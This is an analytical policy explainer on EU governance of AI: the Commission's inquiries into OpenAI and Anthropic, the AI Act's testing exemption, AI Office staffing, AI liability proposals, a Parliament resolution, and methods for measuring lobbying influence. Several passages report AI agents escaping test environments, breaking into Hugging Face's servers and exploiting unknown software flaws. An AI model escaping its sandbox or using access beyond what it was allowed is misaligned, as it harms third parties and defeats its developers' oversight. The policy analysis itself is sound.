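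Virkkunen admitted to ECO that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies themselves do not always know what their agents are doing. This is a weakness in any duty to report incidents, because a company that does not look for them will have none to report. Anthropic found its three cases only after OpenAI's agents were in the news and it went back through more than 140,000 test runs.

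In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Such requests are a preliminary step, and the Commission had not found that either company broke the law. It is also unclear whether MEPs' complaints sped up the Commission's actions, since officials were already talking to both companies in July.

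### Does the Act apply to a model that is still in testing?

The companies have a legal defence that might end these cases early. Every incident in the table happened during testing, and Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service".

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks this settles the matter. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it escaped from its test environment, and that the law's drafters had never imagined the problem. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, is less certain. He told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the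 market, and that applying it to unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions".

The Commission rejects the companies' defence but has described its own position in at least three ways. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". An unnamed official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The New Indian Express reported that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told AFP that the Commission can act against any provider "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU market.

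The broadest of these versions is hard to reconcile with Article 2(8) unless the company eventually sells the model. If it does, the company must assess risks while it trains and tests the model, and the Commission can ask to see that work once the model is on the market. Bloomberg's sources described a similar approach, in which an escape would be evidence that the company had assessed its risks badly. But this would not cover a model that a company tests but never releases.

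The narrower version, in which an escape itself triggers the law, is attractive because it would cover AI systems that are not on sale. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, and it made no difference to them whether the agents that broke in were on sale. Officials compare an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory, according to Euronews. But laws on dangerous viruses also apply inside the laboratory, so inspectors can check the safeguards before anything gets out. Under the Commission's reading, the AI Office would have to wait for an escape before it could act.

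The research exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that they ran no such trial, because they meant to keep their agents inside a closed environment. But the exemption covers only work done before a model goes on the market, so it gives a company much weaker protection if it was testing a model that it already sold in the EU. The AI Office therefore has good reason to ask exactly which models were involved.

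Benifei and three other MEPs warned of a gap in the current rules, which they said do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase" and leave Europeans "unprotected". They think the Commission made this problem worse by dropping its plans for AI liability rules. Their warning is in tension with Benifei's demand that the AI Office act at once with the powers it has. The two positions are compatible if he means that the office should inspect models already on sale while legislators deal with the rest, but a company's lawyers could still cite his warning in its defence.

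MEPs cannot settle the dispute. If the Commission fines a company and the company appeals, the EU's Court of Justice will decide what Article 2(8) covers, probably years after the incident. Changing the wording would be quicker only if the Commission proposed it, and the Commission insists that the rules are "fully fit for purpose".

### How many people work at the AI Office?

Published figures for the AI Office's staff differ. Euronews reported that the office had about 100 people in May 2025 and planned to have 140 by the end of that year. In the first half of 2026, Virkkunen replied to Müller that it had more than 140, including over 40 in the safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds. The European Commission's website lists more than 125 staff, a figure AFP used in October. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted 36 staff in late July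 in the safety unit, which evaluates models. Days later, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

Some of the differences may come from counting vacancies or temporary staff, or from an outdated web page. None of the figures suggests that more than about 40 people were evaluating the world's most capable models when the Commission's powers began. Britain's AI Security Institute, which studies such models but does not enforce a law, had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

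An MEP writing in European Business Review asked for more than 200 people in two of the AI Office's units alone, and compared this with the Commission's promise of 200 staff to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The comparison is fair as a measure of ambition, but a larger budget would not help the office compete with companies for engineers if the Commission's hiring rules and pay scales stayed the same.

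More staff would not solve two other problems. The EU needed months to get access to Mythos for testing because of American export controls, and an EU official told AFP that this could happen again. The same official conceded that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies while it depends on their technology. President Trump has already threatened retaliation over fines on Google under another law. Benifei has called for the AI Office to have "political backing" and "operational independence" to address this problem, but Parliament cannot give the office either, and the commissioners decide how much conflict with Washington they will accept.

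### The request for a standing committee

The *Request for the Establishment of a Standing Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2026 letter on Dario Tamburrano's website, asks for a standing committee on AI and robotics. Its 45 signatories are all MEPs and include five of Parliament's 14 vice-presidents. Sixteen signatories belong to the EPP, fifteen to the Socialists and Democrats, nine to Renew and four to The Left, and one sits with no group. No Green signed, nor did anyone from the three groups to the right of the EPP.

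The letter describes artificial superintelligence as something that the United States and China are competing to build. It warns that Europe could fall behind and become dependent on others, but does not discuss whether people could control such a system. The letter is therefore not evidence that 45 MEPs worry about extinction.

The letter's signatories argue that a committee would let Parliament monitor the technology systematically and adapt the law in time. It would have permanent staff and could hold hearings and draft reports in its own name, which the working group cannot do. But it would have no more power over the AI Office than existing committees do. It might also take work from the two committees that wrote the AI Act, although the signatories promise that it would not displace them. Benifei, McNamara and Voss, the three MEPs most active on enforcement, did not sign.

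Creating a new standing committee requires a proposal from the group leaders and a vote in plenary. Parliament can do this mid-term, as it did in January 2025 when it gave defence and public health their own full committees. The group leaders do not appear to have answered the letter publicly, and by early December 2026 the working group was still the only body in Parliament devoted to the AI Act.

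## Can a debate or resolution in Parliament lead to new law?

A debate or resolution can lead to new law, but only if the Commission turns Parliament's request into a bill and the Council accepts it, and the result may look little like what MEPs asked for. In 2020 MEPs requested a law that would make operators of dangerous AI systems pay for damage even if they had not been careless. The Commission proposed a weaker law in 2022 and abandoned it in 2025. In November 2026 MEPs asked for something much bigger, an international agreement on AI modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. This time they used a type of resolution that obliges the Commission only to reply.

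### AI liability, from request to withdrawal

On 20 October 2020 MEPs voted by 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, for an Article 225 request on civil liability. Axel Voss wrote the request and attached a complete draft regulation based on strict liability, under which victims must prove who caused the damage but not that anyone was at fault. Operators of high-risk AI would owe up to €2 million for death or injury and up to €1 million for damaged property or serious financial loss. They would also need insurance, as car owners do. The Nomad Today's *EU Parliament recommends stricter liability rules for AI operators* gave medical care and self-driving cars as examples of high-risk uses. Operators of other AI would be liable only if they were at fault, but they would have to prove that they had been careful.

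Earlier in 2020, the Commission had already published a report on the problems AI causes for existing liability rules, according to *AI liability directive*, the European Parliament's page tracking the file. Ursula von der Leyen had also promised in 2019, before taking office, to answer Article 225 requests with a legislative act. Parliament's resolution may therefore have shaped or sped up a proposal that was coming anyway.

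That proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 28 September 2022, still required victims to show fault but made this easier in two ways. A court could order a company to hand over evidence about a high-risk system. If the victim then showed that the company had broken a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage, the court could presume that the breach had influenced what the AI did, unless the company disproved it. The Commission postponed the question of strict liability, promising to review it within five years of the deadline for member states to apply the directive, which was set at two years after adoption.

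Technology industry associations objected even to this. Axios' *Next up for AI in the EU* (2023) quoted Mathilde Adjutor of CCIA Europe, who called the liability plans "extremely complex" and warned about the cost of insurance. Guido Lobrano of ITI worried about the combined burden of the AI Act, the new directive and a revised law on defective products.

MEPs did little with the proposed AI liability directive until they had finished the AI Act. In September 2024 Parliament's research service published a study by the law professor Philipp Hacker that recommended broadening the directive, as Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* reported. Hacker wanted the directive to cover general-purpose AI and to combine fault-based and strict liability. His proposal was closer to what MEPs had requested in 2020 than to the Commission's text.

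By then MEPs no longer agreed on the directive. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish Conservative who drafted the consumer protection committee's opinion, thought it was premature and unnecessary. Voss, now the rapporteur for the legal affairs committee, argued that one set of rules would be simpler for companies than 27 national ones. But Stieffatre's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* also quotes him as saying that if the directive added no value, "we will consider dropping it". He planned to present a draft report on 4 June 2025 and did not expect a plenary vote before early 2026, more than three years after the Commission's proposal.

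On 11 February 2025 the Commission listed the directive for withdrawal because it saw no foreseeable agreement. The formal withdrawal followed in the second half of the year, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026), which describes a reversal in EU policy. When MEPs passed the robotics resolution in 2017, they were mainly concerned with who pays after an accident. The EU has since written a long law on preventing harm from AI and has left most questions of compensation to national law.

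### The attempt to revive it

Voss and Brando Benifei soon asked the Commission to include an updated directive in the digital simplification package it was preparing for the end of 2025, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*. The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission presented that November, contained no liability rules. In *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks*, Lagodinsky accused the Commission of "surrendering" and argued that the withdrawal did not make things simpler for companies, because it left them with different rules in each country.

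In a 2025 study for Parliament, the law professor Andrea Bertolini concluded that current rules could not cope with opaque, autonomous AI systems, according to CADE's *EU study calls for overhaul of AI liability rules*. Voss's adviser Kai Zenner answered the industry's point about insurance in *Europe struggles to address AI liability*, arguing that clear liability would give companies "predictable, priceable risk" and so encourage them to adopt AI. He and Adjutor could both be right, because developers' insurance bills may rise while the companies that use their products face less uncertainty. But insurers set prices from past claims, and there have been few claims over autonomous AI, so a clear law would not make the risk easy to price at first.

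Lagodinsky and Vogelezang (2026) claimed in *Why Europe Needs Conversational Liability for AI Harms* that when conversational AI causes harm, "no one is legally responsible". This is an overstatement, because national negligence laws also apply to AI companies. Victims have a right to compensation but may be unable to prove their case.

The AI agent incidents of 2026 gave the campaign new examples. Báo Mới's *EU đề xuất quy định trách nhiệm pháp lý với AI* reports that in September Voss, Benifei, Michael McNamara and Kim van Sparrentak called for an AI Liability Act. They wanted it to make companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic liable for damage even in unforeseen situations, and to lower victims' legal costs. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* quotes their warning of "legislative gaps", which included the testing exemption. The four MEPs come from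 different political groups that together hold well over half of Parliament's seats, but they do not have a majority because Voss does not speak for the whole EPP.

This became obvious on Thursday 22 October 2026, when MEPs debating the global governance of AI in Strasbourg spent much of the time on liability. Alex Agius Saliba, speaking for the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Van Sparrentak wanted a liability act that also covers development and testing. Voss also included liability in his proposals. But Arba Kokalari, also of the EPP, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook, parts of which were not yet in force, according to Stanciuc.

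Kokalari's reply is a stronger argument against new safety duties than against compensation rules. Fines under the AI Act go to public funds, so a company whose servers an AI agent has wrecked gets none of the money. Benifei had made this point in an interview shortly before the debate. Soares reports that he also said victims struggle to prove fault and causation when an AI system makes its own decisions.

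The Commission sent Jozef Síkela, the commissioner for international partnerships. He said the Commission had supported the directive but member states had not. "There was a big reluctance by the Council to take this forward," he told MEPs, and he saw no prospect of an early agreement. He said the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability. According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Henna Virkkunen had repeatedly said at a summit in Dublin the week before that the AI Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents.

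Síkela's account omits that Parliament had not adopted a position when the Commission announced the withdrawal, so Parliament and the Council had never begun to negotiate. The Commission was predicting a deadlock. It may well have been right, given the Council's reluctance and the split among MEPs, but nobody can now check. Van Sparrentak suspected another motive and told the Commission to "stop scrapping rules to please" President Trump. The announcement came on the day that his vice-president, JD Vance, attacked European technology rules at a summit in Paris. But the Commission prepares its annual programme over several months, so the timing is weak evidence that it acted to please Trump.

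The debate therefore produced a public explanation but no promise. MEPs had also asked for the directive's revival in a written question (E-003743/2026), which the Commission must answer. Another Article 225 request would put more pressure on the Commission, because it would have to give detailed reasons for refusing.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, Stanciuc reports, citing Politico. He did so after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. His idea is narrower than the MEPs' because it would cover only models with this capability, which excludes most AI systems. Still, his support makes it harder to argue that no developer could accept liability rules.

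### What would a victim have to prove?

Suppose a company in Ghent hosts websites for small shops. An AI agent being tested by an American developer escapes its test environment, breaks into the company's servers and deletes customers' data. Repairs and lost business cost the company €400,000. The table shows what the company would have to prove in court under three sets of rules.

| Question | National fault law today | Withdrawn proposal of 2022 | Parliament's request of 2020, if the agent counts as high-risk |
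|---|---|---|---|
| Was it the developer's agent? | Company must prove it | Company must prove it | Company must prove it |
| Was the developer careless? | Company must prove it | Company must prove it, with some help if the agent counts as high-risk | Irrelevant |
| Did the carelessness lead to the break-in? | Company must prove it | Court may presume it | Irrelevant |
| Did the break-in cause the loss? | Company must prove it | Company must prove it | Company must prove it |
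| How could the developer still win? | By showing that it took reasonable care | By showing reasonable care, or by disproving the presumed link | By showing an event outside anyone's control |

At present, the company would normally sue under Belgian law, because the damage happened in Belgium. Its chances would depend on how the agent escaped the test environment. If the developer had left that environment connected to the internet by mistake, as Anthropic did, the company could fairly easily argue that the developer was careless. If the agent had used an unknown software flaw, as OpenAI's agents did, the developer could answer that no reasonable precaution would have stopped it. The company would need the developer's internal records to challenge that, and a Belgian court might struggle to obtain them from California.

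The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, would not help this company. Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD* explains that the EU updated its old product rules partly to avoid creating an entirely new regime for AI. Software now counts as a product, and a victim must prove a defect but not carelessness. The directive does cover some aspects of liability, as Síkela said, but only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for data they use professionally. A shopkeeper who had stored family photographs on the server might have a case, though the developer could defeat it by showing that it had never put the agent on the market.

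The withdrawn proposal would have helped the company less than many of its defenders imply. A court could have ordered the developer to disclose evidence only about a high-risk system, and the AI Act defines those mostly by use, such as recruitment or policing. A general-purpose agent in a hacking test would probably not qualify. The company would then have to show that the developer was careless without seeing the developer's records. Even after that, the court could presume that the carelessness led to the break-in only if it found the link excessively difficult to prove. Hacker recommended including general-purpose AI to address this weakness. An MEP who wants to protect victims of escaped agents should therefore ask for more than the return of the 2022 text.

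Under strict liability, the company would only need to trace the agent to the developer and show what the break-in cost. The developer could not defend itself by arguing that it took precautions or that the agent acted independently. Bertolini's study recommends the same approach, but would also excuse a defendant if the victim had been reckless, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*. For instance, the company might lose part of its claim if it had ignored warnings about its security for months.

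Strict liability also has a gap, because Parliament's 2020 text applied it only to listed high-risk AI systems, and in 2020 nobody would have thought to list an agent under test. The Commission could have added such agents later. Until then, the developer would have had to prove it had been careful, which would still have put the harmed company in a better position than the 2022 proposal would have. Even strict liability does not help a victim who cannot find out whose agent caused the harm, so a new act would also need to make developers keep logs that allow others to identify their agents.

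### The resolution of 12 November 2026

Three weeks after the liability debate, MEPs adopted their resolution on the "institutional aspects" of AI in European integration. Manolis Kefalogiannis, a Greek member of the EPP, was the rapporteur. According to The Brussels Times, MEPs wanted an agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, to cover technologies with global consequences for security and society, and the EU would take a leading role. TRT Haber reports that they also wanted safeguards in AI development that do not hold back innovation or competitiveness.

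The clause predates the October plenary debate in which Voss and others compared AI with nuclear weapons. Taralej's *ЕП* reports that it was already in the draft that the constitutional affairs committee adopted earlier that month, with the same concern for innovation. The committee had been discussing the subject since the spring. At a meeting with members of national parliaments, held by mid-April, speakers called for closer international cooperation on AI and a role for the European Parliament in its global governance, according to the Bulgarian article *Вигенин*. The committee was therefore already interested in international rules before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, though the attack may still have influenced the choice of nuclear non-proliferation as the model.

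The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is an odd model for this resolution. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had tested a weapon before 1967, and commits them to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promise never to acquire such weapons, accept inspections and get access to civilian nuclear technology. Applied literally to AI, these terms would leave the most capable models with the United States and China and forbid Europe from building its own. Yet in the same resolution MEPs want the EU to scale up European technology and gain "strategic autonomy" in AI. They probably had inspections and shared limits in mind. Before anyone could negotiate, the Commission and the Council would have to decide what each state may keep and how inspectors would verify it.

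The text passed with 405 votes, more than the 361 that an Article 225 request needs, but it was an ordinary own-initiative resolution. The Commission has three months to answer specific requests in writing, which means until 12 February 2027 if counted from the day of the vote. It does not have to recommend negotiations, and it could reply accurately without changing any of its plans. In October Síkela had already listed the G7, the G20, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the international network of AI safety institutes as places where the EU works on AI, and said that the EU wanted to do more on testing and verifying models.

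The EU has negotiated a treaty on AI before. In November 2022 the Council of the EU authorised talks on a convention on AI, human rights and democracy under the Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 states. The Commission signed it for the EU in September 2024, less than two years later. But the convention largely leaves out national security, which an agreement modelled on non-proliferation would have to address directly. Such an agreement would also need the United States to take part, and Trump opposes regulating the industry. McNamara responded in October that the EU had to talk to people it disagrees with, including China and "sometimes allies in the United States". Parliament could refuse consent to a finished agreement, but it could not make China or the United States sign one.

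### The AI observatory

Parliament can act on another of the resolution's requests without Washington or the Commission. MEPs proposed a "European Parliament AI observatory", an administrative unit that would help committees assess how AI laws work in practice and how AI affects democracy and the balance of power between the EU's institutions. Kristian Vigenin, the Bulgarian Socialist who also wants an EU agency for AI, had called for an observatory at the spring meeting, though the idea may not have originated with him. He argued that Parliament needed its own experts and closer scrutiny, and complained that it had no direct control over the AI Office.

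Parliament's Bureau could set up such a unit without a new EU law, but it would still have to find the staff. MEPs described the observatory as budget-neutral, so its experts would presumably come from existing departments, such as the research service, or give up other work. STOA already commissions studies on AI, and the working group already follows the AI Act. An observatory would add little if it mostly wrote more briefings, but it would be useful if it gave committees people who can read a technical safety report and spot what a company has left out. It could not demand documents from an AI company.

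The committee's draft also included a proposal to add a principle of liability for harm caused by AI to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. This would be a slow way to help the company in Ghent, because the Charter has the same legal status as the EU's treaties and every member state would have to agree to change it. The Charter mainly binds EU institutions, and national governments when they apply EU law, so a victim would still need an ordinary law setting out who pays and what the court must establish.

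### What a new liability law would need

The Commission's two liability proposals, both published on 28 September 2022, are the closest thing to a test of what gets a request from Parliament into law. The revised Product Liability Directive became law on 23 October 2024, while the AI Liability Directive never reached negotiations. Parliament's 2020 request had raised both subjects, so its enthusiasm then cannot explain the different outcomes. The product directive updated rules that every member state had applied for decades, so governments had less to object to. The AI directive would have changed how national courts handle evidence and fault in AI cases, which many governments regard as a national matter.

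A new liability act would probably need a qualified majority in the Council, meaning at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy, which resisted binding rules for foundation models in 2023, have about 47 per cent of the population between them. They could block the act with any one other government. But they may be more open to liability, because European companies are currently more likely to be the victims of an escaped agent than its developers. The three governments did not have this reason when they were defending Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

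The Commission would have to propose the law, and it has reasons to wait. It has only just loosened parts of the AI Act, and it can argue that nobody yet knows how well the new product rules will work. But a long wait could leave MEPs too little time to finish an AI Liability Act before the European elections of June 2029. The Product Liability Directive took almost 25 months from proposal to adoption, and at that speed the Commission would have to propose the new act by about March 2027.

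## How can influence on EU decisions about AI be measured?

A group has influenced a law only if the law would have been different without it. Even when a group gets what it asked for, lawmakers might have done the same thing anyway. Nobody can rerun the AI Act negotiations without the Future of Life Institute or OpenAI, so political scientists rely on indirect evidence. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) describes three ways to gather it. Researchers can ask people which groups they think had influence, measure how close the result came to what each group wanted (preference attainment), or follow the documents and decisions that link a request to a result (process tracing).

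Influence takes several routes, and Dür doubts that any one method can measure them all. A group can talk to lawmakers, campaign to change public opinion, or try to affect who becomes rapporteur. A company may not need to lobby if politicians already worry that it will invest elsewhere. Opposing groups can cancel each other out, so a group that seems to have achieved nothing may have prevented something worse. Bertuzzi's claim about effective altruists in the AI Office concerns another route, the choice of officials.

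### Asking the people involved

The simplest method is a survey. Researchers ask groups about their own influence or that of their rivals, or ask outside experts to assess every group. The answers can take every route of influence into account, but they measure a group's reputation for influence. Dür gives the example of EU trade policy, where non-governmental organisations complain that business has all the influence and business lobbyists complain of the reverse. A group may exaggerate its influence to impress its members or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. Its rivals may also exaggerate its influence, hoping for a public backlash against it.

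The Future of Life Institute has described its own influence in different ways. In its *2022 Annual Report* (2023), it called itself a "crucial contributor" on the AI Act. In its *2023 Annual Report* (2025), it claimed to have "positively influenced US and EU policy development", and in the *2024 Annual Report* (2026) its leaders described the Act as a milestone "that we helped shape". But in its December newsletter *Wrapping Up Our Biggest Year Yet* (2023), the institute credited "pushback from AI experts, academics, civil society organizations, and many others" with rescuing the rules on foundation models. It mentioned its own articles and a table comparing the proposals as part of that effort.

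These statements are compatible, since the newsletter covers a few weeks of a long negotiation. Still, the annual reports are written for the institute's supporters, who want to know that their support achieved something. Politico also credited the institute with influence, in an article that reported criticism of it. But a group and its critics both have reasons to make the group seem powerful, so their agreement is weaker evidence of influence than it looks.

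For a 2024 paper, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy specialists about regulatory capture, which occurs when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself instead of the public. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a way AI companies gain influence, 13 advocacy, ten influence over academics, and nine control over information. The specialists worried most about missing or weak rules, and about rules that favour some goals over others. The paper concerns the United States, and the interviews cannot show how much any policy changed. They are more useful for identifying where to look for influence, especially since agenda-setting may not show up in any amendment. Dür warns that experts tend to repeat accepted beliefs, such as that big companies are powerful.

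### Measuring the distance to the outcome

Preference attainment replaces opinions with a comparison. The following example is invented. Imagine a scale on which 0 means no duties for general-purpose models and 100 means the strictest duties anyone has proposed. The Commission's proposal is at 0 and the final law is at 50. Safety groups want 80 and companies want 20. Each side's gain is the amount by which its distance shrinks:

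gain = |position − proposal| − |position − law|

Safety groups: |80 − 0| − |80 − 50| = 80 − 30 = 50

Companies: |20 − 0| − |20 − 50| = 20 − 30 = −10

The safety groups' distance falls from 80 to 30, while the companies' rises from 20 to 30. The safety groups seem to have beaten the companies.

Now suppose that no lawmaker ever read a word from either side. ChatGPT came out, lawmakers tried it, and they were alarmed enough to move from 0 to 50 by themselves. Every number above stays the same, yet the safety groups had no influence whatever. To measure influence, a researcher needs a number that nobody can observe, the law that would have passed without the group:

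influence = |position − law without the group| − |position − actual law|

| Invented history | Law without the group | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone moved lawmakers | 50 without safety groups | Safety groups: 30 − 30 = 0 |
| Safety groups supplied half of the movement | 25 without safety groups | Safety groups: 55 − 30 = 25 |
| Companies held back a much stricter law | 70 without companies | Companies: 50 − 30 = 20 |

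In the last row, the companies moved the law 20 points towards their position, although their gain was negative. The law ended up further from their position than the proposal had been, but it would have been much further away if they had not tried to influence it.

Dür also discusses paired comparisons, a variant that the political scientists Piet Verschuren and Bas Arts developed. In each pair of groups, the one whose position is closer to the outcome gets a point, or each gets half a point if they tie. In the example, both sides end up 30 points from the outcome and tie, although the safety groups won easily in the first calculation. Researchers then have to judge whether a group's success was its own doing. The variant also penalises ambitious demands. If the safety groups had asked for 100 instead of 80, they would have ended up 50 points away and lost to the companies, even if their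 demand had pulled the law upwards. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, because *n* groups form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which means 190 pairs for twenty organisations.

Groups may also misstate what they want. Companies that would accept 20 might ask for 0 as an opening bid, and a researcher who believed them would overestimate how much they lost. A single scale is also misleading if groups care about different clauses. Dür points out that a group that wins on only a fifth of the issues may be quite influential if that fifth includes everything it cares about.

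The method works better across many laws, because chance events such as ChatGPT's release may help one side in one case and the other side in the next. It can also detect secret influence. *When and why does business lose* covers the positions of more than 1,000 non-state actors on 70 laws that the Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. Business was less successful overall than citizen groups. It could protect its interests when there was little conflict between groups, or when Parliament's role was restricted. The survival of the AI Act's duties for powerful models fits this pattern, since the conflict was fierce and Parliament had full powers. The AI Omnibus fits it less well, because companies got the delay they wanted for high-risk systems even though Parliament had full powers there too.

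Dür cites a project on 98 issues in American politics, which found that a group's financial resources were a weak predictor of its success. Meta's budget in Brussels is therefore poor evidence of the company's influence.

Researchers need to know what each group wanted before they can measure how far the outcome was from it. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, collected organisations' positions on AI from responses to public consultations. All types of organisation expressed concern about AI and supported some regulation. Businesses were less concerned than the others and wanted laxer rules, and the gap was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector. This is consistent with France and Germany's resistance to the rules for foundation models in 2023, though the study covers organisations, not governments. Tallberg and colleagues did not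 measure who got their way. Their data could be a starting point for doing so, but respondents choose to take part in consultations and know that officials will read their answers.

### Comparing lobbyists' texts with the law

Klüver (2009), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence Using Quantitative Text Analysis*, proposed estimating positions by computer. A researcher runs the groups' submissions and the final policy through a program and sees who ended up closest. One program, Wordscores, needs reference texts whose positions are already known, for example one letter that wants strict rules and another that wants none. It scores every other text by which vocabulary it resembles. Wordfish needs no reference texts. It models how often each word appears:

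log(expected count of a word in a text) = length of the text + how common the word is + (weight of the word × position of the text)

The first two terms are adjustments that the program estimates from the data. The weight shows how strongly a word separates the two ends of the scale. If "safeguards" is frequent in some submissions and "burden" in others, both words get large weights with opposite signs, and the program uses these weights to place each text. In Klüver's test case, both programs gave results close to those of hand coding.

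The programs ignore word order, so they treat "the Act should cover foundation models" and "the Act should not cover foundation models" as almost identical. The scale may also separate lawyers from engineers instead of supporters of strict rules from supporters of lax ones. Adriana Bunea and Raimondas Ibenskas published objections to using the technique on interest groups, and Klüver (2015) replied that none of these objections prevents researchers from using it successfully. Her case is strongest for consultations, where hundreds of organisations write about the same proposal in a similar format. An open letter about losing control of civilisation and a regulation full of cross-references share so little vocabulary that a measured distance between them would mean very little.

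Klüver later applied her approach to Commission consultations in a book. According to LSE's *Book Review* (2013), she attributes influence to coalitions and argues that it depends on the information, citizen support and economic power their members supply together. This complicates any single organisation's claim to influence. For example, in October 2022 the Future of Life Institute published a letter from ten civil society groups, which is quoted in Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022). If the letter persuaded anyone, it may be impossible to separate the institute's share of the credit from the others'.

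*Language at the Heart of Lobbying Dynamics* (Loehr, 2022), a student thesis at Lund University, used automated text analysis on the AI Act. Loehr avoided interviews because talking to the lobbyists might have affected the results. The thesis appeared two years before the law was finished, so it cannot explain the duties for the most powerful models.

A more direct method is to check whether adopted amendments contain sentences from a submission. A long, unusual match is good evidence of copying, but both texts may have copied from a third. For example, the AI Act's recital on systemic risk borrows from the Bletchley Park declaration, so a campaigner who had quoted the declaration in a letter to MEPs would appear to be the source of the recital's wording.

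Nobody appears to have published a systematic text analysis of how MEPs talk about existential risk. Ariel, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, watched the plenary debate of 13 June 2023 and was surprised that many speakers mentioned the open letters and existential risk as a real concern. This is one viewer's impression of a single debate, and the viewer was listening for the subject. A proper analysis would need transcripts from several years and search terms in all 24 official languages. People would also need to read each passage, because a keyword count would have recorded the AIDA committee's 2022 report as a sign of growing concern, although the report mentioned superintelligence mainly to play it down.

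### Following the steps

Researchers who use process tracing look at what a group wanted, whom it met, how officials responded and whether the group was satisfied with the result. Dür describes a well-known example, Maria Green Cowles's study of how the European Round Table of Industrialists contributed to the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty that prepared the single market. Her evidence was the group's access to decision-makers, the appearance of its ideas in decisions, and the timing of its activities.

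Process tracing allows researchers to test other explanations one by one, but the record usually has gaps. If lobbying happened behind closed doors, a researcher may find no evidence and wrongly conclude that there was no influence. Lobbyists and officials also misremember events or have reasons to slant their accounts. Researchers also have no agreed standard for how much influence counts as a lot. Dür cites a study of an oil companies' forum that had succeeded in preventing a European compensation fund for oil spills. The researcher still judged the forum's influence to be small. Dür thinks process tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment to overestimate it, so he recommends combining them.

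Some evidence deserves much more weight than the rest. The usual rule is:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the claim that a group influenced a law starts at even odds. The group's request appears in the law. The chance of that is 90 per cent if the group was influential and 70 per cent if it was not, because many others asked for the same thing. The odds therefore rise from 1 to about 1.3, which raises the probability from 50 to 56 per cent. Now suppose instead that an internal memo is found in which an official says the group changed her mind. The chance of finding such a memo is only 20 per cent if the claim is true, but 1 per cent if it is false. Finding it would raise the odds from even to 20 to 1, or 95 per cent, while failing to find it would lower the probability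 only to about 45 per cent.

### Did the Future of Life Institute help bring general-purpose models into the AI Act?

If the institute influenced the decision as it claims, we would expect it to have made its requests before lawmakers acted, been in contact with the people drafting the text, and had those requests appear in the final version. Ideally, someone involved in the decision would also have named the institute as a reason for it.

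| What to look for | What is known | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An early request | Position paper of August 2021, nearly four months before Slovenia's draft and nine before France's | The claim needs it, but others could have had the same idea |
| Contact with lawmakers | A speech at Parliament's hearing in March 2022; advice to the Council presidency, by the institute's own account | Shows an opportunity |
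| Its requests in the text | France's draft of May 2022 included the duties requested at that hearing | Weak, because these were standard duties for high-risk AI |
| Lawmakers who mention it | Twelve MEPs responded to its pause letter in April 2023 | Shows attention; they were already preparing the rules |
| Internal documents that credit it | None has come to light | Would be the strongest evidence |

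The institute made its case early. It sent the Commission feedback on the Commission's white paper on AI, then published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* in August 2021, according to its project page *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*. On 21 March 2022 its president, Max Tegmark, told Parliament's hearing that general-purpose systems should have to comply with Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Jones, 2022, *FLI March 2022 Newsletter*). France's text of 13 May, written for the Council, applied that article and several others to these systems. But in Parliament, which Tegmark had addressed, the two rapporteurs proposed nothing on general-purpose AI in their draft report a month after his speech.

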